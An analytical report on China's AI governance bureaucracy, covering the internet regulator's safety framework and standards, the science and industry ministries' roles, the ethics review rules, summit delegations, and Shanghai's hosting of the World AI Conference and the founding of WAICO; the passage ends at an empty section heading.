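The voluntary Framework would affect companies mainly through technical standards. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry out the Framework's first version. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications.

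By mid-2026, the Framework had become the plan for batches of new standards, according to Sheehan. TC260's new AI safety working group, WG9, leads many of them. Sheehan expects WG9 to become important to how the Chinese state understands and handles the risks of the most advanced models. He writes that over the previous two years, the CAC and its technical bodies had also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and practical problems with agents.

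Labels are much easier to standardise than tests for dangerous abilities. An inspector can see whether a video has a label, but testing whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen requires biologists, secure facilities and an agreed threshold for how much help is too much. The second version recommended an "AI safety assessment system" without settling these matters, and for open-source models it offered little beyond stronger assessment of inherited security flaws. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's standards were immature and that its testing for extreme risks lagged behind US testing.

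They still expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The CAC has a head start because it already has a filing system, staff who deal with AI companies, and a rule requiring tests before a model's release. It could add a test for cyberattack skills to the existing system. But it has no comparable experience judging biological or nuclear risks, and China still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models.

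### From cyber sovereignty to AI sovereignty

The CAC's best-established idea in international affairs is cyber sovereignty, the claim that each state has the right to govern the internet within its own borders. From the 1990s, the United States promoted an open internet that companies and civil society would help govern. China resisted, but found few supporters at first. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes how controls on online information have since spread, mostly for domestic reasons, including to democracies such as India and Indonesia.

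The same idea appears in China's AI diplomacy, including the sovereignty clauses of the Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2025 China and the other BRICS countries called "digital sovereignty" a key to governing AI. Wang sees this principle as closely matching China's older position on the internet, which puts state authority before international human rights standards. The principle is useful to the CAC at home because foreign governments that accept it have less ground to object to political filters in Chinese models.

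Zhuang made the connection himself in November 2026, when he called for respect for each country's "network sovereignty" and, in the same paragraph, for a widely accepted framework for governing AI. He also used the formula about equal participation, decisions and benefits that Ma Zhaoxu had used at the UN. The regulator and the diplomats clearly share a vocabulary. But the Foreign Ministry has its own cyber diplomats, so the idea of sovereignty could have entered China's AI position through them or through the CAC.

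The CAC promotes these ideas at the World Internet Conference, held each year in Wuzhen, eastern China. The 2026 meeting drew about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions (Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released*, 2026). Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries discussed "people-centered" AI. Premier Li Qiang gave the event political weight by opening it with a speech on how the internet could serve people better as AI advances (Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances*, 2026).

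Open-source technology "took center stage" in Wuzhen, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). A year earlier, bodies under the CAC had warned that open models could help criminals. Xi has also called for openness, which increases China's influence abroad because foreign developers can freely build on Chinese models.

Through Chinese models, the CAC's content rules for Chinese internet users can also affect people in countries that never agreed to them. Wang cites a study by the China Media Project, a research group, which found that a chatbot in Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Foreign developers can retrain such models, but some tried and failed to remove the bias from a DeepSeek model, and others did not try.

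### Diplomatic wording in a technical document

TC260 closely copied some of the wording in its first Framework from Xi's Initiative, which was published eleven months earlier. The committee warned that people could use AI to "interfere in internal affairs of other countries, social systems, and social order" and to endanger their sovereignty. The Initiative lists the same four things in the same order. The committee also wrote of "unilateral coercive measures" that create obstacles to development and "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", and the Initiative contains almost the same complaint. Both texts also use the phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" to describe security.

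The two texts differ much more on weapons. The Initiative calls on countries to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, but doesn't mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 names those weapons and explains how AI could make them easier to obtain. The technical text therefore seems to have taken its political language from the diplomatic one, and its detail about extreme risks from the specialists or from foreign research they had read.

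It is harder to show that wording passed from the Framework to Xi's speeches. Zhuang quotes Xi telling the World AI Conference in July 2026 that measures to prevent loss of control must keep up with the technology, and that AI must always remain under human control. The point about loss of control resembles the Framework. But the phrase about human control was already in the 2023 Initiative, so Xi may have been repeating his own text.

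TC260 published both versions of the Framework in Chinese and English, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek took as a sign that it was writing for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer disagree, at least about the second version. They point out that it came out during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, only a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented its AI+ cooperation initiative instead. The Framework has also led to Chinese standards, and they conclude that it is mainly for Chinese agencies and companies.

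Their view is better supported, because a translation takes little effort and a series of standards takes years of work. But a document written for domestic use can still serve diplomacy. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in a state newspaper, presented the document as a response to global risks. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that it brought China closer to international norms such as "trustworthy AI" and offered a "China solution".

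### Real concern or a claim to territory?

One explanation for the CAC's wider agenda is that people in and around it have become worried about extreme risks. Hong wrote that the second version brought existential risks into policy, and China Daily reports his view that its new principle must guard against dangers to human survival. Sheehan and Singer, who have followed these rules for years, think the technical detail may be giving real weight to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. Measures such as circuit breakers and limits on training data are more specific than propaganda usually is.

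However, the experts who wrote those passages may be more worried than the officials they advise. The binding rules still aim mainly to control political content, and Zhuang's own list of AI dangers is mostly deception, crime and addiction.

The other explanation is that the CAC is defending its position among rival agencies. It had already lost some power over data to the planning commission, which was also gaining influence over AI. The CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC maintains its influence through TC260 and regular updates to the Framework.

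The internet regulator also has competition in AI safety. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under the industry ministry, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, which sets out its own framework for managing AI risks in industry. The academy noted that it had produced an AI safety framework in 2022, two years before TC260 did. If safety testing becomes a condition for releasing advanced models, the agency that writes the tests will have power over every leading AI company in China.

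The evidence for rivalry is timing and motive, since no public record shows CAC officials discussing the Framework as a way to gain power. This explanation also depends partly on the first, because claiming responsibility for extreme risks is useful only if senior leaders care about them. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must stay under control.

Both explanations can be true. The CAC's 2021 algorithm rules began with a fear of losing control over the news and ended up protecting delivery workers as well. The public's anger about working conditions was real, and by responding to it the CAC also gained authority over a new part of the economy.

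## What do the science and industry ministries each seek from cooperation abroad?

The science ministry (MOST) plans and funds research, so contact with foreign scientists helps it judge where AI is heading. The industry ministry (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and software, and it benefits when other countries buy Chinese systems and adopt Chinese technical standards. MIIT has taken over some of MOST's domestic work in recent years, but a MOST vice-minister still spoke for China at the global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

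### The science ministry as planner and adviser

According to Sheehan, MOST was probably the main author of the 2017 national AI plan and certainly led in carrying it out. In June 2019 the ministry's expert committee, under Xue Lan, published eight principles for governing AI, including fairness, privacy, controllability and shared responsibility. The principle on open cooperation called for broad international agreement on AI rules and standards, with respect for each country's practices.

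In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms to put the plan and the principles into practice. The science ministry's announcement lists six basic requirements, among them human well-being, fairness, and AI that is controllable and trustworthy. Another 18 apply to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The principles and norms were "soft law", without the force of regulations. Sheehan writes that some of the committee's language later reappeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. These scholars may therefore have had more effect on China's diplomacy than on its companies.

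The 2023 reorganisation of Party and state moved MOST's work on high-tech industry and science parks to MIIT. MOST kept strategy, planning and reform of the research system, and its minister, Yin Hejun, became director of the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Its planning includes "chokepoint" technologies, such as advanced chips, that other countries can deny to China. Sheehan writes that MOST has been less involved in domestic AI rules since then and now influences them mostly by advising the leadership.

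MOST probably seeks cooperation in large part to learn what is happening in foreign laboratories, which it needs to know to advise China's leaders. Sheehan recommends MOST to American officials as the best counterpart for talks about the science of AI and its long-term effects, because it can pass what it hears to China's top leaders.

Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the commission that MOST serves, gave the clearest sign of what that advice might contain. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a danger that is likely but neglected. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that top officials have rarely used the term for a specific risk. Earlier uses of the term in finance coincided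 with concrete government action. MOST may have helped prepare the speech, since it drafts documents for Ding's commission, but it is unclear who wrote it.

In October 2023, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who advise MOST as members of its expert committee, joined foreign scientists in an article warning that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI. The 24 authors wanted governments to register the most advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The article came out almost a year before the internet regulator's technical committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework. But Xue and Gao signed as scholars, and the article did not commit MOST to anything.

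### What Chen Jiachang told the United Nations

MOST officials tend to talk about access and exchange when they address developing countries. On 5 May 2026, vice-minister Chen Jiachang spoke in New York at the meeting on AI capacity building that China and Zambia co-chaired. China's national association of scientists helped organise the meeting, which took place just before a UN forum on science and technology for development, according to iAfrica. It focused on how AI could help countries build their engineering skills, and experts gave talks on specialised topics such as computing in deep space.

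Chen said that China was committed to open-source AI and wanted a platform where countries could learn from each other. China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that he also supported the UN framework and praised the General Assembly resolution that Chinese diplomats had sponsored. Support for the UN is the Foreign Ministry's usual position. The emphasis on open research is closer to MOST's own work, although Xi and the internet regulator also promote open-source AI. Fudan University's summary of the speech does not mention dangerous models.

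MOST's interest in cooperation includes selling and applying technology. In June 2025 Chen spoke about AI at a conference where a side event presented ten uses of AI for Belt and Road countries, in fields such as energy, manufacturing and education. Song Haitao, dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, promised that these uses would be adaptable and bring economic benefits, according to China Daily. His institute also works with MIIT, so the two ministries' contacts overlap.

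### Markets and standards for the industry ministry

MIIT promotes Chinese industry and oversees much of China's standards work, and both roles give it an interest in the technical standards other countries choose. If a country requires factory software to exchange data in a format that Chinese companies already use, those companies can sell there without changing their products, while their competitors may have to redesign theirs.

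The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) represents China in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets standards for telephone networks, radio and, increasingly, AI. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments can write them into laws and purchasing rules. MIIT's decades of experience there let it take part in AI diplomacy without depending on the Foreign Ministry's arms control department.

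At home, MIIT set up a committee for AI standards in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. The committee's draft plan of March 2025 included standards for grading risks, for agents, and for interpretability (how well people can understand why a model produced a result). Concordia AI reports that the committee aimed to finish several of them in two to three years. The plan overlaps with the work of TC260, the internet regulator's standards committee, but MIIT's committee writes standards for particular industries.

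MIIT also deals with foreign governments through regional groups. In July 2026, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group met in Chengdu and adopted a statement on digital technology and AI, according to China Radio International's Hindi service. The next day, MIIT hosted a separate APEC dialogue there on applying the technology. MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, opened the dialogue, and guests included ministers from Thailand and Vietnam, the investment platform Webull reported.

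MIIT takes part in meetings of industry ministers from BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Xi told the group's 2024 summit that China had set up an AI development and cooperation centre for its members. At the September 2026 summit in New Delhi, China proposed more cooperation on open-source AI. Chinese analysts quoted in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026) thought the two countries shared interests in AI applications and digital infrastructure. It is unclear how much of the proposal came from MIIT, because China's leaders present such plans on behalf of the whole country.

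The ministry's role is much clearer in a UN centre in Shanghai, the Global Alliance on AI for Industry and Manufacturing Centre of Excellence. MIIT, the UN Industrial Development Organization, the city government and Song's institute founded it at the World AI Conference in 2024. The Shanghai government's *Global AI cooperation hub opens at Grand NeoBay* (2025) describes it as the first international institution under the UN framework devoted to AI cooperation.

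The centre opened in August 2025 in a new office complex, in a technology district with more than 13,000 companies. The first organisations to move in included the Technical University of Madrid and a Singapore-based AI institute. The city's announcement gives a telephone number for others that want space in the building. MIIT probably values the centre because foreign governments and manufacturers can meet Chinese suppliers there under the UN's name. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the centre will test models or set limits on them.

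### CAICT and the companies' safety promises

MIIT does much of its work on AI safety through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), its main research academy for the field. CAICT helps write standards, and it tests and certifies products. It also plays a leading part in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions. MIIT, MOST, the planning commission and the internet regulator directed the alliance's founding in 2017.

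MIIT seems to be the closest of the four to China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice-minister, attended the alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026 as chair of its strategic committee. A deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department and CAICT's president also attended, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*.

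The alliance took up AI safety in the autumn of 2023. CAICT asked it to create a committee on the subject, and the two started a project called "Deep Alignment" on making AI systems act in line with human values. In December 2024 the alliance persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, to endorse a set of AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to:

- pay for dedicated safety teams;
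- test their models, including through "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave;
- protect their data, software and hardware;
- be more open and allow outside oversight;
- study the safety of advanced systems, especially agents and robots.

Nobody can force a company to keep these commitments, but CAICT followed up by asking the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the data they used for testing. It pointed them to policies OpenAI and Anthropic had written for their own models. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT seriously intended to carry out the commitments.

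AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds the Chinese promises very close to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Concordia AI notes, however, that the Seoul text puts more weight on thresholds. A company that sets a threshold decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. Safety teams and testing are useful, but without a threshold, a company that finds a dangerous ability can still argue that it need not stop.

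Three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments by early 2025, so some developers had accepted risk thresholds in principle. In July 2025, the companies' domestic commitments appeared again at the World AI Conference under the name of CnAISDA, the Chinese safety network, with slightly more on international cooperation.

MIIT has a commercial reason to support this work, since foreign customers may trust a Chinese model more if its developer has made the same promises as American companies. The work also keeps the ministry's academy, CAICT, involved in safety while other agencies extend their roles. These reasons are inferences from MIIT's mandate, and people at CAICT may also think the work is worth doing.

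### Ethics review moves to the industry ministry

In an ethics review, researchers must explain a risky project to a committee, which can reject it or ask for changes. Hospitals have long used these reviews for experiments on people. China's Party leadership and cabinet set out a general policy on science ethics in 2022, and MOST led the work of turning it into a procedure.

MOST and nine other bodies issued the procedure in September 2023. The notice lists MOST first, MIIT third, and the science and technology commission of the Party's military commission last. The military body's inclusion is a rare public sign of the armed forces' interest in a rule that covers AI. According to the notice, the Central Science and Technology Commission had approved the procedure. MOST had become that commission's office only months before.

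Under the 2023 measures, institutions working in ethically sensitive fields must set up review committees with at least seven members. Three kinds of AI project also need a second review by outside experts, according to Concordia AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion;
- highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk.

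The third kind could include many advanced models. Concordia AI notes that Chinese rules seldom require a review while a system is in development. An ethics committee could therefore examine a powerful model that its developer never released, which the internet regulator's filing system might miss.

MIIT then took the lead on a separate version for AI. It opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, lists MIIT first and MOST fourth among the issuing bodies. MIIT and nine other bodies adopted the final trial version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments*, and announced it on 3 April. Sheehan dates the final rule to 2025, but only the draft came out that year.

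Much of MOST's work remained after the change. Reviewers must focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). MOST's expert committee included all of these terms in the basic requirements it published in 2021. Like the 2023 list, the new rule also singles out systems that combine people and machines, Zhu (2026) reported in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*. Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, told Yao (2026) in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* that the rule was an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics system.

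MIIT added its own priorities to the 2026 rule. The rule encourages innovation in the technology used for ethics reviews, and the word "services" in its title refers to help for organisations that must carry out these reviews. The draft let companies hire an outside body instead of setting up their own committee. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that MIIT began trials in May 2026 in provinces with national pilot zones for using AI in industry. MIIT chooses those zones. The notice gave discrimination by algorithms and emotional dependence on AI as examples of the risks.

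The change of lead ministry shows that MIIT gained authority over AI and MOST lost some, but it is weaker evidence that the two ministries fought over it. By 2025 companies were building most of China's leading models, and MIIT knew those companies better than MOST did. The 2023 reorganisation had already given MIIT some of MOST's work with industry. MOST also remained one of the issuing bodies, and its general procedure still covered other sciences. MOST may have objected to losing the AI part, or it may have been glad to hand over the detailed work.

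One aim of the 2025 draft of the rule was also to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation*. Some of the Initiative's language had come from MOST's experts, so MIIT was citing a diplomatic text that partly repeated MOST's earlier ideas.

### Whom China sent to the AI summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. China took part in all of them and supported the main statement at three.

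| Summit | China's representative | Main statement open to China | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister, MOST | Bletchley Declaration | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Official lists name the country but no delegate | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier and Xi's special representative | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed |
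| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice-minister, MOST | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed |

Official records show that Zhang, who oversees MIIT, represented China at the Paris summit, although Asia Society writes that a MOST vice-minister did. Two days before Zhang left, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) that he would attend at the host's invitation. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) then reported his speech at the summit and his meeting with President Emmanuel Macron. A MOST vice-minister may have travelled with him.

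China attended the ministers' session in Seoul, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). Twenty-seven other countries and the European Union adopted a statement there, which China did not join. They agreed to work together on thresholds for "severe" risks, such as a model that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) gives another example, models that evade human oversight.

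China may have disliked the detail. It had signed the more general Bletchley text, and on military AI it likewise endorsed a general statement and then stayed out of a more specific one. But it also had a reason to feel left out in Seoul. National leaders had met online the day before, and ten countries and the European Union had adopted a separate declaration. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024) lists the signatories, which are mostly American allies. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

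Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, signed the Seoul commitments for companies, which include promises about severe risks. The Chinese government did not prevent this, even though it would not join a government statement on the subject.

The Paris and New Delhi texts required less of their signatories. More than 60 parties signed the Paris statement, which mainly promoted AI development, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes that declaration as non-binding, with seven broad principles that include wider access to AI, economic growth and secure systems. Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026) reported that 91 countries and organisations eventually supported it.

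### Why the delegates changed

The subject of each summit seems to explain China's choice of delegate for Bletchley and Paris, but it explains the choice for New Delhi less well. Bletchley was about the dangers of advanced models, and China sent Wu, a former AI scientist. Paris focused less on safety and more on putting AI to use, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes, and China sent the vice premier in charge of industry. New Delhi was about growth and access, which would have suited MIIT at least as well as MOST, but China again sent a science official.

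The invitations better explain the difference between Bletchley and Paris. Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them at the last minute, Sheehan writes, while France sent an early invitation addressed to China's leader. Xi did not go to Paris, so he needed someone senior to go in his place. As special representative, Zhang could meet Macron and discuss relations between the two countries, which a vice-minister could not easily have done. Zhang's work with MIIT may have had little to do with the choice to send him.

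India had also hoped for high-level guests. Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025) reported that more than 50 heads of state were due to attend. China had its invitation by the end of December 2025 but sent only a vice-minister. Relations between the two countries were just recovering, and an Indian diplomat quoted by NDTV treated China's attendance as a good sign in itself. The summit also fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, and one participant found hardly any Chinese people there. A leader-level invitation may therefore make it possible for China to send a senior delegate, but it doesn't guarantee one.

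A shift of power from MOST to MIIT is the least convincing explanation. If MIIT had been replacing MOST abroad, an MIIT official would probably have led the delegation in New Delhi. Instead, Chen spoke at the plenary session on 19 February 2026, only a month before MIIT and its partners adopted the ethics rule. Officials from the Foreign Ministry and MOST went with him, according to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan founded. One of the institute's scholars had earlier helped prepare the summit's final documents over several rounds of talks.

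The delegate's ministry also made little difference to China's basic message. Wu, Zhang and Chen all presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Wu said more about keeping AI under human control, Zhang invited foreign developers to a conference in Shanghai, and Chen spoke about helping developing countries. Each topic suited both the host's agenda and the speaker's job, so it is unclear from the speeches which mattered more.

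## What does Shanghai gain from hosting AI diplomacy, and does it shape policy?

Shanghai gains business, prestige and the leadership's attention from hosting the World AI Conference (WAIC) and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing promoted WAIC at the Paris summit, where he invited foreign developers to Shanghai. WAICO has had its seat in the city since July 2026, though China is still setting it up. Shanghai built much of what made it a suitable host, but there is little sign that the city decides what China proposes there.

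### What the city controls

Shanghai has the same rank as a ministry, so the Foreign Ministry cannot give it orders. The city has more political weight than its rank suggests, because its Party secretary usually sits on the Politburo, as the foreign minister, Wang Yi, does. Li Qiang was Party secretary from 2017 to 2022, and the conference began during his tenure. He then became premier, and in 2025 he proposed WAICO. Xi Jinping also held the Shanghai post for a few months in 2007.

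The city has money to spend on AI, and it controls land and buildings. In July 2024 it launched an AI investment fund of about 22.5 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion), and a year later it offered companies 1 billion yuan in vouchers for computing power, models and training data. In 2023 it opened a centre on the riverside in Xuhui district where start-ups that build large models share offices, computing power and advice on regulation.

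Shanghai can make local rules too, as long as they do not conflict with national law. In September 2022 its legislature passed a regulation to promote the AI industry. High-risk products go on a list and need a compliance review. Developers of lower-risk products disclose information in advance, and officials step in if something goes wrong. The regulation also lets departments list minor offences that they will not punish. But companies in Shanghai file their chatbot models with the internet regulator (CAC) through its local office, and the city has no separate approval system.

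Shanghai does most of the work of putting on the conference. Donghao Lansheng, a company owned by the city, runs it, and the city supplies the halls, the security and many of the staff. The Foreign Ministry's diplomats can draft a declaration and invite ministers, but the ministry would need a partner like Shanghai to hold an AI exhibition for hundreds of companies.

### What it hopes to get

The Shanghai government puts business first in its own publicity, as in the headline *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). More than 800 companies exhibited at the 2025 conference. An industry minister from another country who comes for a governance meeting can also meet suppliers at the exhibition, which helps the city attract investment as well as buyers.

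Shanghai also competes with other Chinese cities for talent and companies. Many of China's best-known AI developers are based elsewhere, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, Moonshot and Zhipu in Beijing, and Huawei and Tencent in Shenzhen. Shanghai has MiniMax and StepFun, which are strong but less famous abroad. But for one week a year, nearly all of these companies come to Shanghai. In 2026 the conference drew 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal, according to the Shanghai government.

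Approval from Beijing may matter more to Shanghai than any of these benefits. Xi visited the Xuhui centre in April 2025 and told the city to strive to lead in all aspects of AI development and governance. This gave Shanghai a mandate in governance as well as industry. Local officials depend on the Party leadership for promotion, so they had a strong reason to look for projects that fitted the instruction. Li Qiang proposed WAICO three months later, but Xi's remark does not prove that he had already chosen Shanghai for the organisation.

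### From industry fair to diplomatic event

The first conference, in September 2018, was mostly about industry. The planning commission (NDRC), the science ministry (MOST), the industry ministry (MIIT) and the CAC hosted it with Shanghai and the national academies of science and engineering. The Foreign Ministry was not a host, but Xi sent a letter offering to develop AI with other countries, protect security together and share the results. China's leaders therefore saw a diplomatic use for the conference from the start.

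The Foreign Ministry became a co-host of the event in 2024, nine months after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Its diplomats needed places to promote the initiative at the time. That year the event also gained a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and issued a Shanghai Declaration on the subject.

| Conference | Most senior Chinese speaker | Main diplomatic result |
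|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Vice Premier Liu He | Xi's letter on cooperation |
| July 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Global AI Governance Action Plan and the WAICO proposal |
| July 2026 | President Xi Jinping | Founding of WAICO |

The guest list also changed. In 2025, ministerial-level officials from over 30 countries attended, as did a UN under-secretary-general and Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In 2026, 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives. In *World AI Conference*, Wu (2026) counted more than 140 forums over the four days, many on global governance.

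Hosting diplomats gave Shanghai a larger conference with a more senior audience, and the event remained a trade fair. In 2025, domestic agencies still helped host it and companies still came to sell. The Foreign Ministry gained a venue that foreign officials already had commercial reasons to visit.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The city's other main contribution is the technical expertise of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that opened at the 2020 conference and develops the InternLM family of open models. It also belongs to CnAISDA, the Chinese safety network. Foreign researchers can discuss experiments with the laboratory's scientists, which they could seldom do with diplomats or internet regulators.

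In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sorts models into three zones for each danger, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers can release green-zone models with ordinary precautions. They should add protections to yellow-zone models and control who uses them, and they should stop developing or deploying red-zone models. The laboratory tested recent leading models and put all of them in the green and yellow zones.

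These zones are the kind of thresholds that Chinese companies' safety commitments of December 2024 lacked, so the laboratory has gone further on paper than the national industry association. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba follow it. Chinese officials can cite the laboratory's work as serious research on extreme risks without committing to act on the results.

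It is unclear whose views the laboratory represents. It depends on official support and is part of Shanghai's plans for AI, but its safety researchers also belong to an international field with its own concerns. The framework resembles the policies of foreign AI companies more than anything in the city's industrial plans, which may simply reflect agreement with the same arguments. No public evidence shows that the laboratory helped write the WAICO agreement.

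### How China founded WAICO

Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the opening of that year's conference, and named Shanghai as the provisional choice for its headquarters. In the state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), people involved in the plan said they wanted the organisation to help developing countries build their own AI capacity and to bring countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards closer together. They hoped this would eventually produce global standards with broad support. They said China chose Shanghai to make use of the country's strength in AI, and the city's in particular.

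Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had formally presented it at a multilateral summit. Like the officials in July, he named strategies, rules and standards as the areas of cooperation. His support made the project much harder for any ministry to delay, but it did not visibly change the plan.

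On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai. Representatives of 28 other countries also signed, including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia sent a senior official from President Vladimir Putin's office. UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched the ceremony, and the next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

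Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The members come mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, with a few from Europe, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Six of the first 29 are former Soviet republics.

### What the agreement provides

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote cooperation on AI and the global governance of AI, and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its headquarters is in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three more specific functions:

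- bringing technical standards into line with one another;
- making sure that different countries' AI systems can work together;
- supporting open-source AI.

None of the three involves inspecting a laboratory or restricting a model. Common standards could include safety tests, but they could equally cover data formats or how machines in a factory connect.

WAICO's two main organs are a Council, which makes decisions and can admit observers, and a Secretariat, which carries out the decisions, according to SESEC. The Foreign Ministry's summary of the agreement gives no details of funding, voting or the number of ratifications needed before it takes effect.

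Those details will largely determine how much control China has. If the Council decides by consensus, China can block anything it dislikes, but so can every other member. If it decides by majority, a group of smaller countries could outvote China. Funding could matter as much as voting rules, because an organisation that gets most of its budget from its host will find it hard to ignore the host's wishes.

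Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed body with 14 other AI institutions and agreements just before the signing. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University. They gave each body up to five points for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point, while the Global Partnership on AI, a mainly Western group, got four. The July agreement has since given WAICO a charter, a list of members and at least a plan for a secretariat.

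They also measured what each body cares about. They scored its founding texts on seven groups of principles and combined five of the scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2.0, the European Union's AI Act scored −2.0, and the UN's new AI dialogue and scientific panel scored zero. Of the 15 cases, only WAICO and Xi's 2023 Initiative were open to every country and also leaned strongly towards sovereignty and development.

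The result fits what Chinese officials have said about WAICO, but the formula treats safety as the opposite of development. If each theme can earn at most one point, a body with full marks on all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards development, however seriously it took safety. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a founding statement with negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. Their scores are better evidence of how China presented WAICO than of what the organisation will do.

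### Ratification and the missing secretariat

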